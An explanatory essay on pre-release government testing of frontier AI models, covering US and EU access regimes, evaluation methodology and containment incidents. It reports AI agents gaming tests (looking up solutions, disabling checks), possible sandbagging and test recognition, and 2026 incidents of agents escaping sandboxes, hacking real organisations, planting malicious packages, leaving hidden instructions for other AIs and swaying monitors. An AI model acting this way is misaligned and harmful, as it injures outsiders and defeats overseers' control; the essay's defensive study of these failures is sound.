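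Section 3(c) rules out reading section 3 as authority for a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit, but officials can still restrict a model under another law. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer seeking a remedy for a leak would have to rely on an agreement or another law. The law firm Ropes & Gray advises developers to study the intellectual-property terms before they opt in. It adds that a foreign developer may face objections in its own country to giving a model to an American signals intelligence agency.

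The section has two larger omissions. It covers only cyber capability, so it would miss a model that could help with biological weapons but is poor at hacking. The 30-day requirement also applies only if a release is planned, and a company may keep its strongest model for its own staff. In the comments he edited with Rosen, O'Brien wants the NSA to benchmark such internal models regardless of the company's plans for them.

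### The unpublished framework

The order required a framework setting out the detailed terms of steps 2 to 4. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) reports that a White House official said on 3 August that the framework was complete. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, and the official said that officials were also consulting other companies. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. The official defended withholding the framework by saying that the government need not broadcast everything unclassified.

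Officials showed companies the final text the next day but did not let them scan or photograph it, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and on 13 October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026). Public knowledge of it comes from unnamed people, some of whom were relying on memory.

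According to an earlier Axios *Scoop* (2026), the framework defines a covered model as one that is closed-source and state-of-the-art and poses national security risks, but it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risks". This seems hard to reconcile with the order, which uses a classified cyber benchmark to determine which models are covered. Officials from several agencies carry out the review. They encouraged companies to submit versions close to release, which makes the results more relevant to the product but leaves less time for fixes.

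The models stay in high-security environments with detailed access logs, and "employees would be limited from accessing models". In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, Nolan (2026) takes this to mean the developer's own employees. If she is right, a company would have to restrict its internal use of a model for up to a month, a serious demand. But the phrase could also refer to government employees, which would make it an ordinary precaution against leaks.

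The framework leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that administration officials told companies they were considering adding them. There is a good case for adding them, because a developer can't recall an open model after finding a dangerous capability. But a voluntary scheme would probably miss the Chinese models that worry Washington most. A policy adviser quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) argued that the framework was never the right tool for those models.

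It is also unclear whether a foreign government can be a trusted partner, as Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) pointed out. This matters for UK AISI, which tests American models. If it counts as a trusted partner, it might have to wait until the American review ends.

In September, six companies signed a separate one-page document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Most recently, on 3 December, the signatories agreed to hire external auditors to monitor model safety by the end of the year, as reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These auditors may be useful, but hiring them does not give the government access to the models.

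### Who applies the threshold, and what should be secret

Writing for the Federation of American Scientists, Liu objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it. This objection applies to appeals as well as to undetected mistakes. A developer could dispute a result only to the extent that the NSA let it see the evidence.

Her proposal to use federally funded research centres as assessors borrows from FedRAMP, the US programme for approving cloud services. She also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on the functions they perform. Bearman, another contributor to Rosen and O'Brien, wants access standards for qualified third parties more generally, because government testers may not keep up with the number of new models. Outside assessors would probably catch more errors, but each one adds people and computers through which a model could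 leak. That is a reason to start with centres that already have secure facilities.

It is reasonable to keep the benchmark itself secret. As with any hidden test set, secrecy prevents developers from training on the tasks. It also prevents foreign intelligence services from learning which attacks American experts think are difficult. A published threshold might tempt a developer to aim for a score just below it. Publishing detailed results also carries some risk. Gizmodo, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the directive to CAISI to stop publishing came amid fears that people would misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

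None of this justifies keeping the procedure secret. An adversary learns very little from knowing how long a review lasts, which officials take part, how a company applies or how it can contest a decision. A smaller developer that wasn't at the August meeting needs this information. The government could publish the procedure and keep the tasks and answers classified. An essay in Tech Policy Press adds that any threshold, public or classified, should serve only as a first screen, followed by tests of dangerous capabilities and checks for changes made after training.

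### Compulsory access in the European Union

The European Commission can require providers to give it access to their models, whereas CAISSI has to request it. The Commission has been able to enforce its powers under the EU AI Act against providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Under Article 91, it can require a provider to hand over technical documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. If that information is insufficient, or if the Commission is investigating systemic risks at EU level, it can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can appoint independent experts to do this and request access through programming interfaces or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". A provider that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

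These powers are of limited use before release, although on paper they go well beyond the access a customer account gives. A company becomes a provider under the Act by placing a model on the EU market, and the Act sets no testing period before launch. The Commission also needs one of the two grounds in Article 92, so it can't routinely run every new model through a testbed. By early December the powers had been enforceable for only four months, so there is little practice to judge them by.

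### Weighing voluntary and compulsory access

Voluntary access usually comes earlier and can be more extensive. A willing developer can supply a version without safeguards, explain how to run it and help when something breaks. Voluntary access also needs no new law, which is partly why the James Madison Institute supports a proposal for developers to share models with materially new capabilities with CAISI a few weeks before release. But a developer with something to hide can decline or submit a weaker version, and a testing body that depends on developers' goodwill may hesitate to publish an embarrassing result.

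It is debatable how voluntary the American system is. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to them. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, argues from these cases that the framework is voluntary in name only. Conner, who wrote it, is a critic of the administration, but the two cases are strong evidence that officials can delay a release. They are weaker evidence about the framework, because both happened before officials had finished it.

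According to Just Security, courts would block a formal licensing scheme that Congress had not authorized. Informal pressure is harder to challenge, since a company that has "agreed" to a delay has no government decision to appeal. Ropes & Gray warns that voluntary frameworks with wide participation tend to become expected standards, and that companies that stay out may face informal pressure.

A legal power like the EU's can compel an unwilling company to give access, and the authority must state its reasons and legal basis for the request. But the power can't ensure that the company helps the testers use the model well. A reluctant provider might supply only a working interface, making it hard for testers to tell a weak model from a badly configured one.

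Voluntary agreements are the better routine basis for pre-release testing, provided their terms are public. They work best when the government also holds a narrow legal power in reserve, for cases where a developer refuses to submit a model despite good evidence of danger. That power should have a deadline and a right of appeal to a court. The United States has voluntary agreements, but the terms for the NSA route are unpublished. The EU has the reserve power but no testing period before launch.

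## Planning a test, running it and reading the result

Once a testing body has the model, it has to find a way to measure the risk it is worried about, often within a few weeks. Testers make some of the worst mistakes before the first run, when they choose the question and the tasks, and doing more runs won't fix those mistakes.

NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) sets out a method for planning a whole test campaign around an organisation's own aims (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation). *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, 2026) lists its four stages. Testers settle what they need to know ("articulate and organize"), build a test that could provide that information ("define and construct"), run it ("apply and measure"), and work out how much they can conclude from the results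 ("synthesize and interrogate"). NIST published the draft, numbered AI 200-2, in August 2026 and took comments until 6 October. The framework covers AI systems of every kind, so a team testing frontier models needs more specific advice for most of the steps.

In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary practices for choosing objectives and benchmarks, running tests, and analysing and reporting the results. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the ten-member international network of testing bodies, builds on the draft for outside evaluators. The guide formally excludes tests of agents, but NAAIMES expects many of the guide's practices to apply to them too.

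### The question and the threshold

A test needs a more specific question than "How good is this model at hacking?" UK AISI built a range called "The Last Ones" to test whether a model that already has access to a small, undefended company network can take it over without human help. The threat is an attacker who has got in, perhaps with a stolen password, and leaves the rest to the model. The range has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. It doesn't test how the attacker got in or how a security team would respond.

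One way to check whether a question is worth testing is to write down what the government would do after each possible result. If it would do the same thing every time, the test isn't worth running.

The testers should also set the threshold beforehand, meaning the score at which they will treat the model as dangerous. Otherwise, a team that sees six successes in ten may find reasons to think the threshold was always seven. NAAIMES describes a strict version of this rule as best practice, in which staff write, review and approve the experiments and a draft of the report before they start setting up the model. Readers should be suspicious if a threshold first appears in the report that announces the result.

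The threshold also has to allow for chance. Suppose an agency decides to act if a model completes the range in more than half of its runs. With ten runs, the model would have to succeed nine times before a 95% confidence interval lay wholly above one half. That standard is reasonable for deciding whether a tool is good enough to buy, but for a dangerous capability it wrongly requires strong evidence of danger before the agency acts. The agency might prefer to act on a single complete run. With ten runs, it would then catch a model with a true success rate of 30% about 97% of the time, but miss a model with a true rate of 10% about a third of the time (0.9^10 = 0.35).

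According to Marks, NIST also warns in its draft that a measure can stop being a good one once people make it their target (Goodhart's Law). NIST proposes using several complementary evaluations, including tests in real conditions, so that a developer can't satisfy the testers by improving just one score.

### Choosing tasks: DualChem

In October 2026 Scale AI announced DualChem, the first benchmark from a partnership with CAISSI that began in February 2025. The government chose the subject, chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. DualChem has 600 realistic questions whose answers could serve good or bad ends, such as how to carry out a synthesis that works equally well for a useful material and a harmful one. Existing benchmarks had concentrated on openly harmful requests. The questions cover molecular design, synthesis procedures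 and information management. Experts compiled them, and evaluators with PhD-level knowledge reviewed them.

Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the questions. Accuracy was generally about 50%, and the best model reached about 67%. The models' judgements of how serious a question was differed considerably from the experts'. Models usually answered even when they identified a question as potentially dual-use. Madhu Sehwag, Scale's research lead, had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but they did not. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a hacking benchmark, similarly tests whether a model's refusals increase steadily as the work gets closer to a usable weapon. It leaves whoever sets the policy to decide how often a model should refuse.

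Sehwag told FedScoop that the team wanted to study how much "uplift" a novice gets, meaning help beyond what the person already knows. An accuracy score doesn't measure uplift, because a novice who can't tell which third of the answers are wrong might do worse with the model than with a textbook. To measure it, testers would have to give novices a task, let some use the model and others only an internet search, and compare how they did.

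An accuracy score can also lump refusals together with wrong answers. A model that refuses 20% of the questions and answers 84% of the rest correctly is 67% accurate, and so is a model that answers every question and gets a third wrong. The two models call for different responses, because a jailbreak might raise the first one's score to 84% but would do little for the second's. Scale's own figures, as reported by FedScoop, don't separate refusals from wrong answers.

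Scale keeps the questions private for the same reason that NIST hides its AITE data, so that no model can have learned them. OpenAI's chemistry benchmark, MedChemBench, draws on published material instead. *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* describes its 99 problems, built from 117 papers and patents, on which GPT-6.2 Astra earned 84.5% of the available credit. In one problem, the model has to predict the results of later experiments on three compounds. OpenAI left those results out of the prompt, but they may well have been in the training data. OpenAI acknowledges that it can't rule out that the model had already seen the published material, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 推出 MedChemBench 基准，评估 AI 辅助药物研发能力*. The score could therefore reflect chemical reasoning, memory or both.

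The clearest sign of contaminated data is that a model does much better on published questions than on new ones of similar difficulty. Another sign is that an answer includes a detail from the source paper that the prompt left out. Using unpublished questions reduces the risk of contamination but doesn't remove it. Many of the 30 models presumably run on their developers' servers, so the questions stay secret only if those developers agree not to keep them.

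Keeping a task secret does not ensure that it tests the intended skill. UK AISI built a second range, "Cooling Tower", to test attacks on industrial equipment. In April 2026 Mythos Preview failed to complete it. As AISI pointed out, the model had got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of the range, so the failure was not evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. Testers can often avoid this problem by starting some runs past the early obstacles. Reporting each part of a task separately also helps, because a single pass or fail result doesn't show where the model stopped.

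### Elicitation

Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is, and the easiest cause to demonstrate is a small token budget. UK AISI has six cyber tasks that it estimates would each take an expert more than eight hours. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* When the testers removed the limit, it solved the sixth every time as well. A report based only on the capped runs would have described a weakness that the model didn't have with a larger budget.

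The information supplied with a task matters too. *CyberDualEval* tested models with and without a proof of concept, a short piece of code that demonstrates a vulnerability. Supplying one raised a DeepSeek model's successful exploits from 15 to 26 out of 27 in one group of tasks, but only from 14 to 17 out of 24 in another, a rise that could easily be chance. The right version of the test depends on the threat. If attackers can find a proof of concept online, the testers should supply one.

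A score that is still rising when the budget runs out is a sign of weak elicitation. Mythos Preview was still improving on "The Last Ones" at the limit of 100 million tokens, so its April result shows what the model did at that budget, not the most it can do. Other signs are many failures from misread instructions or badly formatted answers, and a score well below the developer's own. NAAIMES recommends first checking a few items against published results, because a provider may be serving a compressed or badly configured copy of the model.

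Testers can also overstate a model's ability if they keep adjusting the prompt until the model does well on certain questions and then score it on those same questions. NAAIMES calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends splitting the tasks into three sets: two to five tasks for exploring by hand, 70–80% for tuning the prompts and settings, and 20–30% that the testers leave alone until the final run.

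NAAIMES treats those percentages as a rule of thumb, and they would be wasteful for a set as large as DualChem. Keeping 20% of 600 questions for the final run would leave 120, and a score of 67% would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. Tuning on 100 questions and reporting on 500 would cut the margin to about 4 points. Testers can't split a cyber range this way because it is a single network, but if they have two ranges, they can tune their tools on one and report on the other.

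### How many runs

Ten runs can establish very little. On "The Last Ones", Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 runs in April 2026, and a newer checkpoint (a version of the same model saved later in its development) succeeded in 6 of 10 in May. These runs are too few to show that the underlying success rate doubled.

The Wilson interval is a good way to show the uncertainty in a success rate from a few runs. For an observed rate p in n runs, the 95% interval is

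(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For 3 out of 10, the centre of the interval is 0.356 and the half-width is 0.248, so the interval goes from 11% to 60%. The simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), is unreliable in small samples. For 12 successes in 12 runs, it gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies certainty that the model never fails.

| Model | Range | Successes | 95% Wilson interval |
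|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 76–100% |

Two intervals can overlap even when the difference between them is real, so the comparison needs its own test. Fisher's exact test suits small samples. The two checkpoints had 9 successes in 20 runs. If those 9 successes and 11 failures were dealt at random into two groups of ten, the split would be 6–3 or more uneven, in either direction, 37% of the time (p = 0.37). The two results are therefore quite compatible with no improvement. The newer checkpoint would have needed 9 successes in its ten runs to bring p below the usual 0.05.

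The newer checkpoint may still be better. It also completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier one never completed it. If the earlier one also had ten attempts at Cooling Tower, the p-value for that range alone is 0.21, and an exact test on both ranges together gives about 0.07. The combined result suggests an improvement, but it is weaker evidence if the analyst decided to combine the ranges only after seeing the results, which is another reason to write the analysis down beforehand.

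The testers would need between 40 and 50 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 30% to 60%. At the median cost of a run on Zero Energy, $168, 50 runs would cost about $8,400, which is small compared with the cost of spending five months building a range. Time is a tighter limit than money, unless the testers can run copies of the range in parallel.

The extra runs would not change some decisions. An attacker who makes five independent attempts has an 83% chance of at least one success if each attempt has a 30% chance of working, and a 99% chance if each has a 60% chance. A government deciding whether to warn companies about the model would probably make the same choice in both cases, but it would need the larger sample to support a claim about how fast models are improving.

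Counting completed steps adds some detail. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in April, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time. But the steps in a run depend on one another, because a model that gets stuck at step 10 never reaches step 11. Ten runs of 32 steps each therefore count as ten observations, not 320, and the report should show how much the runs varied.

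More runs also don't show how a model would do on a different network. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which introduces the report AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on the exact questions in the test, from generalised accuracy, its performance on the wider population of similar questions. Testers often confuse the two. A cyber range is in effect a benchmark with one question. A thousand runs on "The Last Ones" would give a very precise success rate for that network but almost no information about how much success rates differ between networks.

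DualChem gives a more precise estimate because it has 600 questions. If they are a fair sample of dual-use chemistry and each answer is either right or wrong, the best model's score of 67% has an interval of about 63–71% for questions of that kind. The interval for these exact 600 questions would be narrower, because it leaves out the uncertainty from the experts' choice of questions. NIST therefore warns that two models may differ significantly on a benchmark without differing significantly in generalised accuracy.

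A tester with a fixed budget has to choose between adding questions and running each question more times. NIST's report recommends a type of regression that can help with this choice, the generalised linear mixed model. It estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each question, and it separates the variation between questions from the variation between repeated answers to the same question. NIST tried it on 22 models and three public benchmarks. The models averaged about 83% both on word problems about small tables and on questions of logical validity. They tended to get a given table problem consistently right or consistently wrong, while their answers to a given logic question varied more from run to run. A tester with money for 1,000 more answers would do better to spend it on new questions for the table task, but repeated runs would help more on the logic task. The method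 needs more assumptions than a simple average, though the tester can check some of them against the data.

### Human baselines

The best model's score of 67% is hard to interpret without knowing what people would score, and FedScoop reports no result for human chemists on DualChem. The model would be well behind expert chemists if they averaged 95%, but ahead of them if they averaged 60%. The score of a novice with a search engine would be even more useful, because novices are the people Scale is worried about.

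UK AISI measures a task's difficulty by how long it would take a person. It estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete "The Last Ones". For its narrower suite of cyber tasks, it converts each model's success rates into a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in expert time, that the model completes with a given reliability. Experts have been timed on little more than a third of the suite, and the other times are experts' estimates. AISI has only a few human timings for the six longest tasks, which most affect the latest models' results.

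If the experts' estimates were all twice the true times, each model's horizon would also be twice what it should be, but the rate of growth would be unaffected. UK AISI's February 2026 estimate that the horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months would still hold. If the experts overestimated only the long tasks, the horizons of recent models would be too long and the growth would look too fast. Testers can look for this by comparing estimated and measured times on the tasks that have both, to see whether the gap widens as the tasks get longer.

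Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time, and the longest takes an expert only about 12 hours, so the upper end of its time horizon is very uncertain. When a score reaches the top of the scale, the tester should report it as a lower bound.

### Scoring and reading the transcripts

Automatic scoring fails in two directions: it can count a refusal as a lack of ability, and it can count cheating as success.

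*CyberDualEval* checks each phase of a task separately for refusals, first for a block by the provider and then for an explicit refusal by the model. When Anthropic's cyber filter blocks Claude Opus 5.5, the interface can pass the request to the older Opus 5, and *CyberDualEval* stops and records a refusal. A tester who didn't notice the switch would credit Opus 5's work to Opus 5.5. The researchers also read every transcript in which a phase ended without a submission, a refusal or an exhausted budget, which happened in only 3 of the 1,290 phases for the DeepSeek model.

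Cheating is harder to find. CAISI searched its old logs and found models that had looked up published solutions to cyber challenges on the internet. Others had crashed a server by flooding it with traffic instead of exploiting the intended weakness. On coding tests, models had disabled the checks or written code that worked only for the test cases. NIST sorts these into "solution contamination", in which the model obtains information that reveals the answer, and "grader gaming", in which it exploits a gap in the scoring. Solution contamination can spoil even a new test, because the model may find the answer during the run. Cutting off internet access where the task allows prevents much of it.

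CAISI had far too many transcripts for people to read, so it had language models read them first. Each model got a list of known ways to cheat on the benchmark it was reviewing, with examples of what did and didn't count, and a category for anything new. According to NIST, CAISI also gave the models the intended solutions so that they could recognise unintended ones. People then checked each case of successful cheating that CAISI reported. This removes false alarms from the published examples but doesn't show how much cheating the models missed. To estimate that, staff would have to read a random sample of the transcripts the models had cleared.

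A language model that grades free-form answers needs a similar check against human graders. Its errors tend to narrow the gaps between models' scores. If a grader marks one right answer in ten as wrong and one wrong answer in ten as right, a model whose true accuracy is 67% would score about 64%, while a model at 50% would still score 50%. The gap between them would shrink from 17 points to about 14.

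### When a model recognises the test

A model might suspect a test and behave differently if no staff are at work in the company network it is given. NAAIMES advises testers to report, along with the results, any remarks in the transcripts that show this suspicion. It describes measuring unspoken awareness as an open research problem, so a lack of such remarks is weak evidence that the model believed the task was real.

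How much it matters that a model recognises a test depends on what the result is used to claim. A model that takes over a simulated network has the skill to do so, whether or not it recognised the simulation. If it did, it might have been more willing to attack because it thought nobody would get hurt, so the run is weaker evidence of whether it would agree to attack a real company. Recognition is a bigger problem for reassuring results. A model that refuses a harmful request may be refusing only because it thinks it is being tested, and one that fails a dangerous task may be deliberately underperforming.

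Testers can write two versions of a task that differ only in the clues that it is a test, for instance by replacing an obviously fake company name and filling the mailboxes with ordinary correspondence. If the model behaves differently between the versions over enough runs, the clues probably matter. Similar behaviour doesn't rule out the problem, because the model may have recognised both versions as tests.

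### What a second team can catch

NIST lists a joint evaluation exercise by the US and UK testing centres, CAISI and UK AISI. The two have also written a paper on analysing test logs, which NAAIMES recommends to evaluators. There is little public evidence that either team has caught errors by repeating the other's test, so the case for repetition rests mainly on what the centres have found in their own work. CAISI, for example, found cheating in logs it had collected for other purposes, but only when staff went back to them with a new question.

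The easiest way to repeat a test is to have a second team rescore the transcripts. This can reveal cheating, missed refusals and faulty grading, but not poor elicitation, because the runs are already over. To check for that, the second team can run the same model again with its own prompts and tools. A much higher score would suggest that the first team underestimated the model.

Both teams could still share a mistake in the test itself. A second team that borrowed Zero Energy would have had the same router error unless it also checked the network. For a finding that might delay a release, it is worth having the second team build its own small set of tasks for the same question. Different results from the two sets would be evidence that the finding depends on the choice of tasks.

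Two small samples can easily differ by chance. If two teams tested the same model and one got 3 successes in 10 runs while the other got 6 in 10, the difference would not show that either team had made a mistake. If their test conditions were similar enough, they could pool the runs, and 9 successes in 20 would give an interval of 26–66% for the success rate. The teams should decide before they start whether to pool their results and how large a difference they would investigate.

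### Writing the finding

UK AISI's account of its time horizons is a good example of how to state a finding. UK AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, in UK AISI's set-up, with 2.5 million tokens per task, as long as the tasks resemble those in its suite. Leaving out any of these conditions would make the claim much broader than what was measured.

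The April result on "The Last Ones" needs more conditions. Besides having no active defenders, the range lacked defensive software, and the model paid no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, and that it couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. A short finding could read like this:

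The version of Claude Mythos Preview available in April 2026 took over a simulated company network in 3 of 10 runs (95% interval 11–60%), with up to 100 million tokens per run. It completed 22 of 32 steps on average and was still improving at the token limit. It began with access to the network, which had no active defenders or defensive software. The model can therefore take over networks like this one without human help, but the test did not measure its success rate on other networks or against a security team.

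The full report would add the exact version of the model, the state of its safeguards, the settings the testers tried and dropped, and any remarks the model made in the transcripts about being tested. It would also give the threshold and the date the testers set it. When the newer checkpoint arrived a few weeks later, the testers needed to add a line to the finding with that checkpoint's result and interval.

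## Keeping tests contained and handling incidents during them

Testing a capable agent can harm people outside the testbed. To find out what a model can do, testers often switch off its safeguards, give it real attack tools and set it a goal that involves breaking into something. This is safe only if the agent is confined to an isolated network, where it can attack only simulated targets such as a fake company. If someone has left a route to the internet open, the agent can attack a real company instead, and it may be unable to tell the difference.

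Irregular, a contractor that runs security evaluations for AI developers, tested an OpenAI model that had been told it was offline. But the test environment could reach the internet, and the target's made-up name matched a real domain. The model broke into the real site while still treating it as part of the exercise, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*.

Good elicitation makes this hazard worse. Large token budgets and few restrictions help testers avoid underestimating a model, but they also give a stuck agent more time and more ways to look for a solution outside the test.

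### The 2026 cases

The largest case became public on 16 July, when Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and datasets, disclosed an attack on its systems. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates the attack to 11–13 July. On 20 July, OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out. The agents had been working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking ability, in an isolated environment (Paubox, 2026). Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that they escaped, found an unauthorised way to communicate and coordinated the attack, which hundreds of them eventually joined. METR investigated the attack and concluded in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the benchmark's scoring worked.

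OpenAI's agents had been breaking into systems for two months before anyone realised, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. They had also entered a group of OpenAI's own computers and obtained credentials, which exposed some internal data to the public internet. OpenAI let three researchers from the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research investigate, but they could examine only the week of the Hugging Face attack and had only a few days in its offices. OpenAI's own report covers the whole two months in less depth, so public information about the earlier weeks comes mainly from the company. OpenAI also published a plan to strengthen its security and incident response.

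Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 past cybersecurity test runs and found three cases in which models had reached real organisations' systems. It disclosed them on 30 July, and the tests dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. Two of the organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed anything, SC Media reports. In one case, a model tried to solve a capture-the-flag challenge by publishing a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive at the security company Mitiga, attributes the tests' open connection to outside systems to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner.

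Google also confirmed, after about four months, that Gemini had breached three companies in May, according to TechRadar. Meta disclosed incidents involving its coding model, according to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*.

Irregular later attributed the problems its customers had publicly disclosed to one fault in a single evaluation scenario. It fixed the fault, notified the affected parties and described further work on documenting its set-ups and rechecking its environments. When several developers use the same contractor, one mistake can affect them all. SC Media's commentator therefore wants test contracts to give customers a right to find out later whether their runs used a faulty configuration, which is possible only if the contractor records the configuration of every run. A government that hires a contractor should ask for the same record.

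UK AISI's incident began on 25 July, in a test that compared a new cyber range with an existing one. The testers ran seven models and gave the agents internet access so they could download tools. Of the 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 came from Mythos 5 and two from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. Besides the attempt to plant code in a public software project, an agent sent harmful files to real people and left hidden instructions for other AI systems to find. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment, so it did no damage there. UK AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July. The institute published its account a week later, CyberScoop reported.

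Anthropic found three cases in more than 141,000 runs, while UK AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. These figures don't show that Anthropic's agents behaved better, because an agent can't attack an outsider without a route to the internet. All of UK AISI's runs had one, but presumably most of Anthropic's didn't. METR (2026) reported in August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

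### What counts as an incident

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA issued joint guidance on such incidents, which the NSA lists under the title *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*. It sets out ten voluntary practices in five phases: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. ExecutiveGov reports that the practices draw on NIST's general guide to cybersecurity incidents and on CAISSI's experience of testing frontier models securely. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, particularly unreleased ones with reduced safeguards, a description that fits government testbeds as well as developers.

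The agencies define an "SI control incident" as an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the explicit or implicit policies, controls or security measures an operator uses to limit the task or ensure human oversight. An "SI control near-miss" is an event that didn't become an incident but presented "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one", according to the National Law Review. Unlike an ordinary cybersecurity incident, which targets a computer system, a control incident is defined by the AI causing it. An agent can do so without hacking anything, for example by making an unauthorised payment or contacting outsiders without permission.

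The definition doesn't require harm, so UK AISI's case qualifies. It would have been only a near-miss if staff had found agents that could contact the maintainer and evidently planned to, and had stopped them in time.

An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take it. If a criminal hides a command in a web page and an agent obeys it, the agencies treat the action as instructed, because the agent did not depart from its instructions on its own. They also treat an action as instructed if it results from a backdoor that someone planted in the model. This definition separates attacks on a model from failures of control, and the two need different fixes.

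Some of the summer's cases are hard to classify this way. In Irregular's test, the operator told the OpenAI model to attack a named target, and the model attacked the real site with that name. This looks more like an instructed attack on the wrong company than an agent exceeding its task. Either way, the company suffered a cybersecurity incident. In UK AISI's test, later agents followed instructions that an earlier agent had left on GitHub. If the earlier agent counts as an adversarial source, the later agents' actions were instructed. A testing body should record such cases under both headings, so that disputes over definitions don't keep them out of its reports.

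### The five phases, applied to UK AISI's test

UK AISI ran its test more than two months before the American practices came out, so it could not have followed them. They are still a useful standard for judging its account.

In the preparation phase, the agencies advise operators to expect agents to find and exploit mistakes in a set-up. Each control they recommend limits a particular kind of damage.

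- Giving an agent access only to what its task requires limits what it can steal or break.
- If staff discard the test machines after a single use, one agent can't leave anything on them for the next.
- An allowlist restricts the agent to approved outside addresses. Sending that traffic through a monitored gateway gives staff one place to watch it and cut it off.
- Controls on copying model weights, and on running a model out of sight, help ensure that staff can still shut the agent down.

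Staff should also test these controls before relying on them. According to The Vanguard USA, the agencies recommend using AI systems for such tests only where an out-of-scope action couldn't harm critical systems. Organisations should bring in independent auditors, and start a test only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk.

UK AISI had isolated the agents from its own systems, and it found no attempt to break out. The weak point was the internet access it had deliberately allowed. It already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations. An allowlist might not have been enough, because it might have had to include GitHub, which is a common source of hacking tools but also where the agents did much of the damage. A copy of the tools inside the testbed would have been safer but less realistic, since attackers do use the live internet. AISI acknowledged that it had judged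 the risk acceptable for earlier models and had not revisited that judgement quickly enough. In its summary of the incident, it doesn't say who made the judgement or whether senior leaders approved this test.

To detect incidents, operators need to define what each agent may do and monitor four layers: the model, the harness (the software that connects it to its tools), the host machine and the network. The agencies also suggest canaries, which are decoys that no agent should have reason to touch, so any contact sets off an alarm. Agents should have no access to the logs, and staff should test their monitors with hostile inputs, because an agent's records can mislead a monitor. METR used AI models to help analyse the agents' records when it investigated the Hugging Face attack, and its chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, told The Indian Express that the agents' own reasoning often swayed the analysis,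 which he called "very credulous".

UK AISI detected its incident through general security monitoring at the network layer, three days after the behaviour began. A live monitor on the agents' actions could have stopped them sooner. UK AISI also never specifically told the agents that social engineering was out of scope. The summary doesn't mention canaries.

A Mitiga executive argues in TechRadar that the four layers leave out the accounts, permissions and access tokens through which an agent acts on other people's systems. This gap matters in UK AISI's case, where an agent created fake accounts. The service hosting an account keeps its own log, which the agent can't easily rewrite. Investigators should compare that log with the agent's transcript.

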